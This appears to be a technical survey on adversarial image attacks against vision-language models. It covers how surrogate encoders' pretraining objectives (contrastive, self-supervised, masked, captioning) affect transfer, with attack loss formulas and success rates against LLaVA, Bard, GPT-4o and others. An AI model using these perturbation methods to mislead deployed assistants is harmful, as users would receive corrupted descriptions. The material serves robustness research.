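# How the pretraining objective of a surrogate encoder affects the transfer of adversarial images to vision-language models

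## Training objectives of image encoders and how attacks transfer between them

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. To a person, it looks like the original. A model that captioned the original as a dog on a lawn may not mention a dog when it captions the altered copy. Adversarial images can fool image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and vision-language models such as GPT-4o or LLaVA, which take an image and a written question and generate text. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in models that combine text with images, sound or video, 58 of which involved images or video.

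Studies set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel, because an attack that could repaint the whole picture would prove nothing. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8. For a change δ, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Within that limit, an untargeted attack only has to make the model misdescribe the image, while a targeted attack has the harder task of making it describe another image that the attacker chose beforehand.

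An attacker normally uses the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to find a harmful change to an image. In projected gradient descent, the attacker uses the weights to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the output's error. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in those directions, trims the total change back to the allowed limit, and repeats the process.

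Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-4o, so attackers compute the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are public, and then give it to the victim, the model under attack. Sometimes the image works on the victim too, which researchers call transfer. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the victim are. Two models can be similar because they share a training objective, training data, an architecture, or one of their parts, and models that share one of these tend to share others.

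Studies report transfer as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that meet the study's criterion for success. These criteria differ a lot, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count a success in classification when a correct answer becomes wrong. Captions have no single correct answer, so they show the clean image and the victim model's caption to a second vision-language model and count a success when it outputs that the two do not match.

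### How a vision-language model is put together

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder, nowadays usually a vision transformer (ViT), cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors along with the user's prompt and generates the answer. Zhang and colleagues write this as

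$$y = L\big(M(f(I)),\,T\big)$$

where I is the image, T the prompt, f the encoder, M the projector, L the language model and y the text that comes out.

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model and then training the connection. Some leave most of the encoder's weights unchanged. As Jain and colleagues point out, the finished system then inherits the encoder's adversarial weaknesses. Reusing encoders this way also makes them the natural surrogates, because many are public and attacking one takes much less computation than attacking a complete vision-language model.

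### What each training objective makes an encoder keep

An encoder's pretraining objective is the loss it was first trained to minimise, which measures how poorly it performs a task. That task determines which differences between images the encoder must preserve and which it can discard.

Classification is the simplest case. Training adds one learned vector $w_c$ for each category c, and for a picture x with the correct label y the loss, cross-entropy, is

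$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log \frac{e^{w_y \cdot f(x)}}{\sum_{c} e^{w_c \cdot f(x)}}$$

Each product $w_c \cdot f(x)$ is a score, and the loss falls as the correct category's score rises relative to the others. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A photograph of a golden retriever on a beach has the same label as one of a golden retriever on a sofa, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for preserving the beach or the sofa, except where the background helps predict the breed. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that labels often reduce everything in an image to one concept from a predefined list.

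CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), from OpenAI, swaps the fixed categories for captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. Take a batch of N pairs, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the vectors of the i-th image and the i-th text, both scaled to length 1. The softmax contrastive loss is

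$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

with t a learned scale. The first term is a classification problem in which the N captions of the batch serve as the categories, and the second term is the same problem with images and captions swapped. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Anything that helps to pick one caption out of 32,768 lowers the loss, and that covers objects, places, styles and even printed words. A detail that captions rarely mention, such as how far a chair stands from the wall, should lower it hardly at all.

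SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, changes the bookkeeping. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every possible pairing in the batch as its own yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and b is a learned offset that starts at −10. (The equation above follows the paper's pseudocode, which fits this starting value. The equation printed in the paper has the opposite sign before b.) The model therefore starts by treating nearly every pairing as false, which is correct for all but N of the N² pairings. The sigmoid loss gave higher benchmark accuracy than the softmax loss at small batch sizes, and the gap closed as batches grew. This report treats the two encoders as one family because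 both keep the information that links an image to its caption.

DINO uses no text at all. Caron and colleagues cut several crops out of one photograph, two large and several small. A student network gets all the crops, and a teacher network gets only the large ones. Each turns a crop into probabilities over K categories that have no names and no labels, $P_s$ for the student and $P_t$ for the teacher, and the student's weights change so that its probabilities match the teacher's on a different crop:

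$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x\in\{x^g_1,x^g_2\}}\ \sum_{x'\in V,\ x'\neq x} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big),\qquad H(a,b)=-\sum_{k} a_k\log b_k$$

V is the set of all crops, and $x^g_1, x^g_2$ are the two large ones. The teacher is a slowly moving average of past versions of the student. The two networks could minimize the loss by outputting the same probabilities for every image. To prevent this, the training subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs and sharpens the result.

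This training preserves the information that a small crop shares with the whole scene. It also randomly changes the crops' colour and blur, so the encoder can discard those details. The encoder still retains much of the layout. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) repeats a comparison from the DINO work, in which masks taken from the encoder's attention scored 45.9 for overlap with the true outlines of objects when the transformer was trained with DINO, and 27.3 when it was trained on labels.

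DINOv2 scaled the same scheme up to curated data and billion-parameter models, as *GramLoop* (2026) summarises it. In very long training runs, however, the vectors of individual patches get worse. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, introduced a remedy called Gram anchoring. A Gram matrix is the table of similarities between every pair of patches in an image, and an extra loss term pulls the student's table towards that of an earlier checkpoint. According to *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), this preserves the relations between patches while leaving the vectors free to change. For example, rotating all the vectors together leaves the table unchanged.

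The masked autoencoder (MAE) works on pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of an image's patches, run the encoder on the visible quarter, and have a small decoder fill in the rest. *Efficient Masked Autoencoders with Self-Consistency* (2023) writes the loss compactly as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(f(x_v)) - x_m\big\|^2$$

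with $x_v$ the visible patches, $x_m$ the hidden ones and g the decoder, which the developers discard after training. To fill in a missing patch the encoder needs colour, texture and position, and it has no direct reason to sort pictures into kinds of things. A linear probe, which trains one simple classifying layer on top of the frozen encoder, makes the difference visible. MAE's large encoder reached 73.5% on ImageNet this way, and a smaller DINO encoder reached 78.2%. When He and colleagues went on to retrain the whole MAE encoder on labels, it reached 84.9%. So the information about categories is within reach, but it does not lie on the surface of the encoder's output. This may matter for an attack that works on exactly that output.

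Caption prediction goes back to text but drops the text encoder. A decoder generates the caption word by word, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{k}\log p\big(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},\,f(x)\big)$$

where $w_k$ is the k-th word (strictly a token, a word or part of one). Radford and colleagues had tried this before they settled on CLIP and gave it up as too slow. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, went back to it with a twist. Late words in a caption are easy to guess from the earlier ones, so they put little pressure on the encoder. For 75% of the training examples, CapPa, their model, therefore has to predict all the words at once from the image alone.

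CapPa can be compared directly with a CLIP model retrained on the same billion image-text pairs, with matched model size and compute. The two scored about the same on ImageNet (81.3% for CapPa, 81.4% for the retrained CLIP), but CapPa led by 62.2% to 56.5% on questions about text inside images. Captioning models also did better on tests that shuffle a caption's words or attributes. CLIP's task of picking the right caption from a batch seldom depends on whether the cup or the table is red, while predicting the next word of a caption often does. The training objective alone therefore changes what an encoder retains, though this affects only some of its abilities.

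*Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) describes AIMv2, an Apple encoder whose pretraining objective falls between those of MAE and CapPa because its decoder generates both raw image patches and text.

Controls like those of Tschannen and colleagues are rare. The public CLIP encoder was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, while the original DINO and MAE encoders were trained on ImageNet. DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) notes that its smaller versions are distilled from a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching the surrogate from CLIP to DINO therefore changes the objective, the data and usually the model size at once.

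### The feature loss

CLIP has a text encoder, and a targeted attack can use it directly. Zhao and colleagues push the vector of the adversarial image towards the vector of a sentence such as "a sea otter with a pearl earring". DINO and MAE have no text encoder, so there is no sentence vector to aim for. A feature loss avoids the problem by comparing images only with images. In the untargeted form, the attacker moves the encoder's output as far as possible from where it started:

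$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

In the targeted form, the attacker moves it towards the output for a chosen picture $x_{\text{tar}}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, $x = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, and an encoder outputs two numbers, the sum of the pixels and ten times their difference. The clean image gives (1, 0). With a budget of 0.05 per pixel, the attacker can raise the first pixel to 0.55 and lower the second to 0.45. The output becomes (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the clean output, so the cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.71. If the target is the image (0.6, 0.4), with output (1, 2), the same change raises the cosine with the target from 0.45 to 0.95.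 The calculation uses no label, caption or text encoder, and the same would hold for DINO, MAE or a classifier with its last layer removed.

On real encoders, the image-to-image loss works well, at least on the surrogate itself. Zhao and colleagues used one CLIP model to score how well images matched a target sentence. Unrelated photographs scored 0.142, and images generated from the sentence scored 0.313. Adversarial images made with the image-to-image loss scored 0.302, close to the generated images, while those made with the image-to-text loss scored 0.570. This much higher score seems to come less from resemblance to the target than from a quirk in how this model's image and text encoders align, and there is little reason to expect another model to share that quirk.

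There are many possible feature losses, because an encoder has many layers and one vector per patch, and an attack can target any of them. The choice makes a large difference to the success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on LLaVA, always with CLIP ViT-L/14 (the large version, with patches 14 pixels wide) as the surrogate. Six earlier methods succeeded 17.6% to 46.0% of the time, and the group's new method succeeded 55.4% of the time. A study that compares surrogates therefore has to use the same attack with each one.

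### Two steps from surrogate to text

Zhang and colleagues describe two conditions for transfer. First, the perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate in architecture, patch size or training data. Second, that change must persist through the projector and the language model and alter the generated text.

The attack in the two-pixel example can fail to transfer at either step. If the victim's encoder outputs the sum and the plain difference, without the factor of ten, the adversarial image gives (1, 0.1). The cosine with the clean output is 0.995, so the output has barely changed. Training sets factors like this one, so the pretraining objective affects transfer. A perturbation carries over when both encoders amplify the same small differences. If the victim instead has the same encoder as the surrogate but a projector that passes on only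 the first number, the encoder's output still rotates by 45 degrees, but the language model receives a 1, as it does for the clean image.

Zhang and colleagues identified the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap between LLaVA and its image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, was 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.11. Importance maps of this kind are noisy, so the result is limited evidence, but it suggests that the patches an encoder emphasises are a poor guide to the patches the language model uses.

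Attack success rates can also differ widely between models that share an encoder. Zhang and colleagues list CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder of both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, an open model from another group. VT-Attack, an earlier method that disturbs the patch vectors and the relations between them, succeeded on 46.0% of images against LLaVA and 99.8% against OpenFlamingo, with the same surrogate. The encoder can hardly explain a gap that wide. OpenFlamingo is also the weaker model, failing on 54.0% of unaltered pictures in a ten-category task, against 7.2% for LLaVA, so some of the gap probably reflects its greater tendency to make errors in general.

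### The encoders inside common victims

A matched encoder is a surrogate identical to the victim's encoder or one from which that encoder was derived. Identifying a match requires knowing which encoder the victim uses. The table lists the victims' encoders as Zhang and colleagues describe them, and the caption success rate of VT-Attack when CLIP ViT-L/14 is the surrogate and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

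| Victim | Image encoder | Objective | Success of VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Softmax contrastive | 46.0% |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Softmax contrastive | 99.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | Contrastive (CLIP variant) | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ViT for images at their native resolution | Not given | 31.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | Not given | 31.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | Not given | 28.2% |

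The two victim models with a matched encoder have the highest rates. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who had less success attacking LLaVA through other encoders, including DINOv2. BLIP-2 has the lowest rate of the six even though its encoder belongs to the CLIP family, so a shared type of objective was clearly not enough for a high rate in that case.

For the last three rows, Zhang and colleagues describe the architecture but not the training loss or the initial weights, and neither can be inferred from a name like MoonViT. An encoder with a new name may have been initialized from a public contrastive model, in which case a surrogate that looks mismatched could be the very model it was trained from. Only the developers' own reports can confirm this.

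Most developers of closed models do not disclose which image encoder they use. Zhang and colleagues attacked three such models with images computed on three CLIP encoders at once, and their method succeeded on 80.0% of images against GPT-4o, 81.7% against GPT-5.4 and 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates may be high because the models contain a component descended from CLIP, or because quite different encoders share the same weaknesses. Nobody outside the companies can currently check which explanation is right.

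## 2016–2023: from ImageNet classifiers to CLIP as the usual surrogate

Until CLIP appeared in 2021, attackers had little reason to consider a surrogate's pretraining objective, because most public image models were ImageNet classifiers and the victims usually were too. Their architectures differed, so early transfer studies mostly tested whether one kind of network could serve as a surrogate for another.

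### Attacking several classifiers at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, downloaded five ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, computed adversarial images on one network and tested them on the others. They set no fixed ε but measured the root mean square change over all pixels, which was about 23 on the 0–255 scale. This is far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, so their success rates look inflated compared with later ones.

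Untargeted adversarial images transferred easily, with 61% to 95% fooling the victim, depending on the pair of networks. A surrogate with a related architecture had no clear advantage. Images from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, and images from ResNet-152 fooled it 82% of the time. Targeted images always worked on the surrogate, but at most 4% made a different network output the chosen category, and allowing larger changes to the image didn't help.

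Liu and colleagues guessed that an image that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool one more. So they attacked an ensemble. For a target category $y^*$, the attack looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, J_i(x')_{y^*}$$

where $J_i(x')_{y^*}$ is the probability that network i assigns to the target and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. They held out each network in turn as the victim and used the other four as surrogates. The table gives the share of targeted images that the victim put in the chosen category.

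| Victim | Best single surrogate | Other four together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The ensemble images had somewhat larger changes (about 30), but larger changes had not improved transfer from single surrogates, so the extra networks probably explain most of the improvement. The three ResNets were the easiest to attack, and each had the other two among its surrogates. GoogLeNet, which had no related network among its surrogates, was the hardest. Similarity of architecture may therefore have mattered after all, at least for targeted attacks.

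Liu and colleagues also sent targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service with its own categories and undisclosed training data. The service gave irrelevant labels to 76% of the images made with an ensemble and 57% of those made with VGG-16 alone. It gave labels close to the target to 18% and 2%, respectively. The researchers judged the labels by eye, so the figures are rough, but the attack did transfer to a system they knew almost nothing about.

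Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of any two of the five networks were nearly at right angles, so a very small step in the direction that misleads one network fastest has almost no effect on the other. Yet when they mapped the region around a photograph of an anemone fish in which each network still answered correctly, the borders of the five regions nearly coincided. Along VGG-16's gradient, the three ResNets even made the same first mistake, classifying the fish as an orange. The maps could not show why separately trained networks had such similar borders and errors.

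### The argument from shared features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced it to the training data. Their argument starts from a definition. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two categories, with label y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

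$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features are useful without being robust. Imagine that cat photographs carry a faint stripe pattern with an average strength of +1 on the 0–255 scale, and that dog photographs carry the same pattern with an average strength of −1. People wouldn't see the pattern, but a network can average over thousands of pixels, so it could predict the label very well. An attacker with a budget of 8 per pixel can change the pattern's strength in a cat photograph from +1 to −7. The pattern is then strong evidence for "dog", although the picture still looks like a cat.

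Training rewards a classifier for using whatever predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. If stripes too faint for a person to see predict an animal's label as well as its ears do, the network learns both. An attack then reverses the stripes, because that is the smallest edit that changes the prediction. Since the stripes are in the photographs, a second classifier trained on similar photographs will probably learn them too, and the same altered image will probably fool it.

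Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise. They altered each training image until a classifier put it in a different category, then relabelled the image with that category. To a person, the new labels look wrong, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the network could have learned nothing useful from the altered images.

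On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. Visible features could explain a small part of this result, because the perturbation may slightly alter them too. A stricter version of the experiment therefore used the same wrong label for every image in a category, so that a network relying on visible features would do worse than chance. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

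To test transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images, as the argument predicts. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and they acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial image exist. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn to classify from them. His result fits the argument well, but it also means that fragile features are only one source of adversarial images.

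The definition of a useful feature depends on the label y, and the argument is about networks that learn to predict the same labels from similar photographs. Surrogates such as CLIP and DINO are trained without those labels, so the stripes may be useless for their objectives.

### The same data with a different objective

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether fragile features remain useful when the training objective changes. They used the same data to train a classifier, a masked autoencoder, a diffusion model (which learns to remove noise from images) and SimCLR (which learns to match two altered copies of one picture). The literature calls SimCLR contrastive, but this report classes it as a self-supervised encoder because it uses no text.

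They first built training images that held only a classifier's fragile features, by changing an unrelated picture until the classifier's internal representation of it matched that of a real photograph. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a classifier trained on these images kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary ones, while the diffusion model kept 14.1%. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR kept 43.3%. When the features came from a classifier hardened against attacks, the diffusion model kept 86.1% and SimCLR kept 79.1%. The fragile features were therefore useful mainly to classifiers, unlike features that survive an attack, which were useful under every objective.

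Li and colleagues added a simple classification layer to each encoder, attacked them all with the same cross-entropy loss, and tested each encoder's adversarial images on the others. The images transferred well between three encoders pretrained as classifiers, despite their quite different architectures. They transferred poorly between encoders with different pretraining objectives, even from the ResNet-50 classifier to SimCLR, which also used a ResNet-50.

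That comparison holds the data, the architecture and the attack's loss fixed, so it is the cleanest evidence from these years that the objective itself affects transfer. If two ResNet-50s trained on the same images have different weaknesses, then shared data isn't enough to give models the same weaknesses. I would still be careful about applying the result to vision-language models, because Li and colleagues used small images, attacked only classifiers, and tested no objectives that involved text.

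The attack's loss also mattered. In a separate test on a single network, attacks that raised either the classification loss or SimCLR's loss changed the other only a little. A surrogate may therefore seem poor partly because the attack's loss does not suit the victim.

### CLIP arrives with the vision-language models

Attacks on vision-language models were already using CLIP when Li and colleagues published in October 2023. In May of that year, Zhao and colleagues had released AttackVLM, an attack meant to make the victim model return a chosen sentence. They used CLIP because its text encoder let them try both an image-to-text and an image-to-image loss. For the image-to-image loss, they used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of each target sentence.

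They altered ImageNet photographs within a perturbation budget of 8/255 and drew the target sentences at random from a public collection of captions. Then they asked six victim models what each image showed and used five CLIP text encoders to score how similar each answer was to the target. These scores are similarities rather than success rates, and an answer about an unaltered photograph already scores around 0.4.

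| Victim | Unaltered photograph | Image-to-text loss | Image-to-image loss | Image-to-image loss, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

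(The image-to-text scores of BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five text encoders, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.)

The image-to-text loss scored far higher than the image-to-image loss on the surrogate, but the image-to-image loss did better on all six victim models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the image-to-text attack overfits to the surrogate.

The differences between victims are much larger than the difference between the losses. BLIP's score rose by 0.305 and LLaVA's by 0.012. BLIP was one of the surrogates, so its rise may partly come from attacking the same model. LLaVA's small rise is more surprising because its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14. However, the two CLIP surrogates that Zhao and colleagues list are a ResNet-50 and a ViT with 32-pixel patches. If those were the surrogates here, sharing a pretraining objective and training data with LLaVA's encoder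 gave them almost no targeted transfer to LLaVA.

Robustness alone doesn't explain LLaVA's result either. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues started from the transferred image and improved it by querying the victim many times with slightly different versions to find which changes brought its answer closer to the target. This raised LLaVA's score from 0.400 to 0.542 and Img2Prompt's from 0.476 to 0.791. Images that mislead these models therefore exist within the same budget, but the surrogates didn't lead to them.

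Zhao and colleagues list two CLIP models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and ALBEF as surrogates in AttackVLM. All of them learned from images paired with text, so AttackVLM could not show that CLIP was a better surrogate than encoders trained without text.

### Google's Bard

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested attacks on commercial assistants in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Their main attack altered images to change their embeddings, the vectors that public image encoders output. Bard misdescribed 22% of the altered images and none of the originals. It refused to answer for another 5% of the altered images, according to *Attack Bard* (2023), their code page. A second attack, which aimed to change the text that complete vision-language models generate, made Bard misdescribe 10%.

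The images from the study also fooled Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. Dong and colleagues later tested GPT-4 with image input, which was fooled 45% of the time. A closer match between the surrogate's and the assistant's encoders, a weaker model or weaker filtering could each explain the differences.

The Bard results are only weak evidence about the effect of the pretraining objective. The 22% success rate is for the embedding attack as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each encoder contributed. Comparing it with the other attack's 10% doesn't help much, because the two attacks used different surrogates and different losses.

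### What makes a good surrogate, according to MF-CLIP

In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers had focused on new attacks and neglected the choice of surrogate. They reasoned that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, not even its training data, should use a surrogate trained on data broad enough to cover whatever the victim might have learned, which makes CLIP look ideal.

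Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared surrogates that all had a ResNet-50 architecture. They tested the adversarial images on classifiers for seven specialised sets of images, including flowers, cars, pet breeds and satellite photographs. Images made with unmodified CLIP transferred less well than those made with ordinary ImageNet models.

Their explanation is that CLIP separates similar categories too weakly. For an image x with the correct label y and a wrong label y′, they define the margin as

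$$\Delta = \cos\big(f(x),\,g(y)\big) - \cos\big(f(x),\,g(y')\big)$$

where f is the image encoder and g the text encoder. When they plotted CLIP's vectors for 37 breeds of cats and dogs, the cats and the dogs formed two clear groups, but within each group the breeds ran together. If a photograph of a beagle scores 0.30 with "beagle" and 0.29 with "basset hound", a tiny change is enough to flip CLIP's answer. That makes CLIP easy to fool. It plausibly also makes it a poor guide, because a change that barely crosses CLIP's border may stop well short of the victim's.

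So they added the criterion that a surrogate must separate the categories clearly, and fine-tuned CLIP to meet it. The fine-tuning puts a classification layer on top of the image encoder and uses a loss that enforces an extra angular gap between the correct category and the others. They then trained a generator network to produce perturbations that fool the fine-tuned CLIP. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the complete method lowered the accuracy of the three types of victim model by an average of 53.6, 59.4 and 54.5 percentage points. The best earlier methods lowered it by 41.7, 41.8 and 38.3 points.

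The fine-tuning can explain only a minor part of this lead over four earlier attacks, although Zhang, Qiu and colleagues credit it for the lead. As a control, they ran those four attacks with the fine-tuned CLIP in place of the usual surrogate. Averaged over the seven datasets, this raised the damage to EfficientNet, one of the victims, by only about 6 points, to between 24 and 28. The complete method reached 53.6 with the same surrogate. The generator probably accounts for most of the difference.

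The 6 points are still informative because the victims were classifiers, and CLIP became a better surrogate once it had been fine-tuned as a classifier on images of the same categories. This closely resembles Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer best between models that share an objective. But the fine-tuning also trained CLIP on the victims' subject matter, so the objective and the data changed together.

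### The belief that these studies left behind

Other systems have since replaced the ResNets, Bard and the first LLaVA, so a 22% success rate from 2023 is not a good estimate for a current assistant. But researchers kept the rule of thumb that CLIP is the best surrogate for attacking vision-language models because those models contain CLIP.

The evidence for the rule was thin in 2023, though the rule was plausible. Many open vision-language models contained a CLIP encoder or a close relative, and Zhao and colleagues wrote that transfer depends heavily on similarity. The rule also suited attackers, who already had CLIP's weights and could use them to optimize an image toward a chosen sentence. But the attacks barely affected LLaVA, which contained CLIP. MF-CLIP compared CLIP with ImageNet models and found CLIP to be the weaker surrogate, although the victims were classifiers rather than vision-language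 models. A proper test would run one attack on surrogates with different pretraining objectives, against vision-language models with known encoders, including some without CLIP.

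## 2024: contrastive and supervised encoders compared, and the role of shared web data

MF-CLIP had compared CLIP with ImageNet models, but only in attacks on classifiers. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on systems that contain CLIP. They attacked public CLIP encoders and measured how much the altered images harmed the performance of 20 such systems. In an appendix, they repeated the attack using an ImageNet classifier of the same architecture in place of the CLIP encoder. The results give the first direct evidence that a contrastive encoder is the better surrogate for attacking systems that contain CLIP, though with some large qualifications.

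### The patch-wise cosine loss

Hu and colleagues call their attack Patch Representation Misalignment. It is an untargeted feature loss that covers the whole encoder instead of just its output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l\in L}\ \sum_{p}\ \frac{f_l^p\cdot f_l'^p}{\|f_l^p\|\,\|f_l'^p\|}$$

Here $f_l^p$ is the vector of patch p at layer l for the clean image, and $f_l'^p$ is the same vector for the altered one. Each term is a cosine, and the attacker changes the pixels to make the sum as small as possible. A ViT-B/16 (the base size, with patches 16 pixels wide) turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 patch vectors plus one vector that summarises the whole image, so with 12 layers the sum has 2,364 terms. A convolutional network such as ConvNeXt has no such patches, so the attack uses the vector of channel values at each location.

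The attack covers every patch and every layer because the attacker doesn't know which part of the encoder the victim uses. Some systems use the summary vector, some use the patch vectors, and some use intermediate layers. The attack uses cosine similarity because CLIP's training compares only the directions of vectors.

The perturbation budget was 8/255. The attack randomly resized the image at each step so that the perturbation would not depend on a single resolution.

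### Twenty victims on four tasks

Eleven of the victims do open-vocabulary segmentation. They label every pixel with a category name from a given list, which can include categories absent from their training data. Their score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, and the results are averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 100.

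On one set of photographs, adversarial images computed with only the public CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder lowered the score of SAN, one of these systems, from 54.1 to 6.1. That was slightly more damaging than attacking SAN directly. When Hu and colleagues did so, with full access to its weights and training loss, the score fell to 7.1.

Six more victim models are object detectors. On average, the best attack cut their scores to 29% of normal on categories from their own training and to 14% on other categories. A detector must rely on CLIP for categories its own training didn't cover, so one would expect a larger drop on those categories if the weakness comes from CLIP.

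The remaining three victim models generated captions, and two also answered questions about images. CIDEr, the caption score used below, measures how closely a caption matches those written by people.

| Victim | Encoder | Measure | Unaltered | ViT-B/16 as surrogate | ConvNeXt-L as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapDec | ResNet-50×4 | CIDEr | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| OpenFlamingo | ViT-L/14 | CIDEr | 87.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
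| LLaVA | ViT-L/14 | CIDEr | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenFlamingo | ViT-L/14 | Correct answers | 31.9% | 20.8% | 26.6% |
| LLaVA | ViT-L/14 | Correct answers | 54.1% | 37.6% | 50.2% |

None of these victims has the same encoder as either surrogate. LLaVA's caption score still fell by almost half, although AttackVLM had barely affected LLaVA the year before. AttackVLM was a targeted attack with a different loss, so the 2023 result reflects that attack's limits more than any resistance in LLaVA to CLIP surrogates.

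The question-answering scores fell less. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because such models often guess from the wording of the question. For example, a model asked about the colour of a banana can answer "yellow" with little information from its encoder.

In the table, the transformer surrogate did better against transformers, and the convolutional one did better against the ResNet. This pattern did not hold for two of the segmentation systems, which have a ViT-B encoder but were harmed slightly more by the ConvNeXt images than by the ViT-B images.

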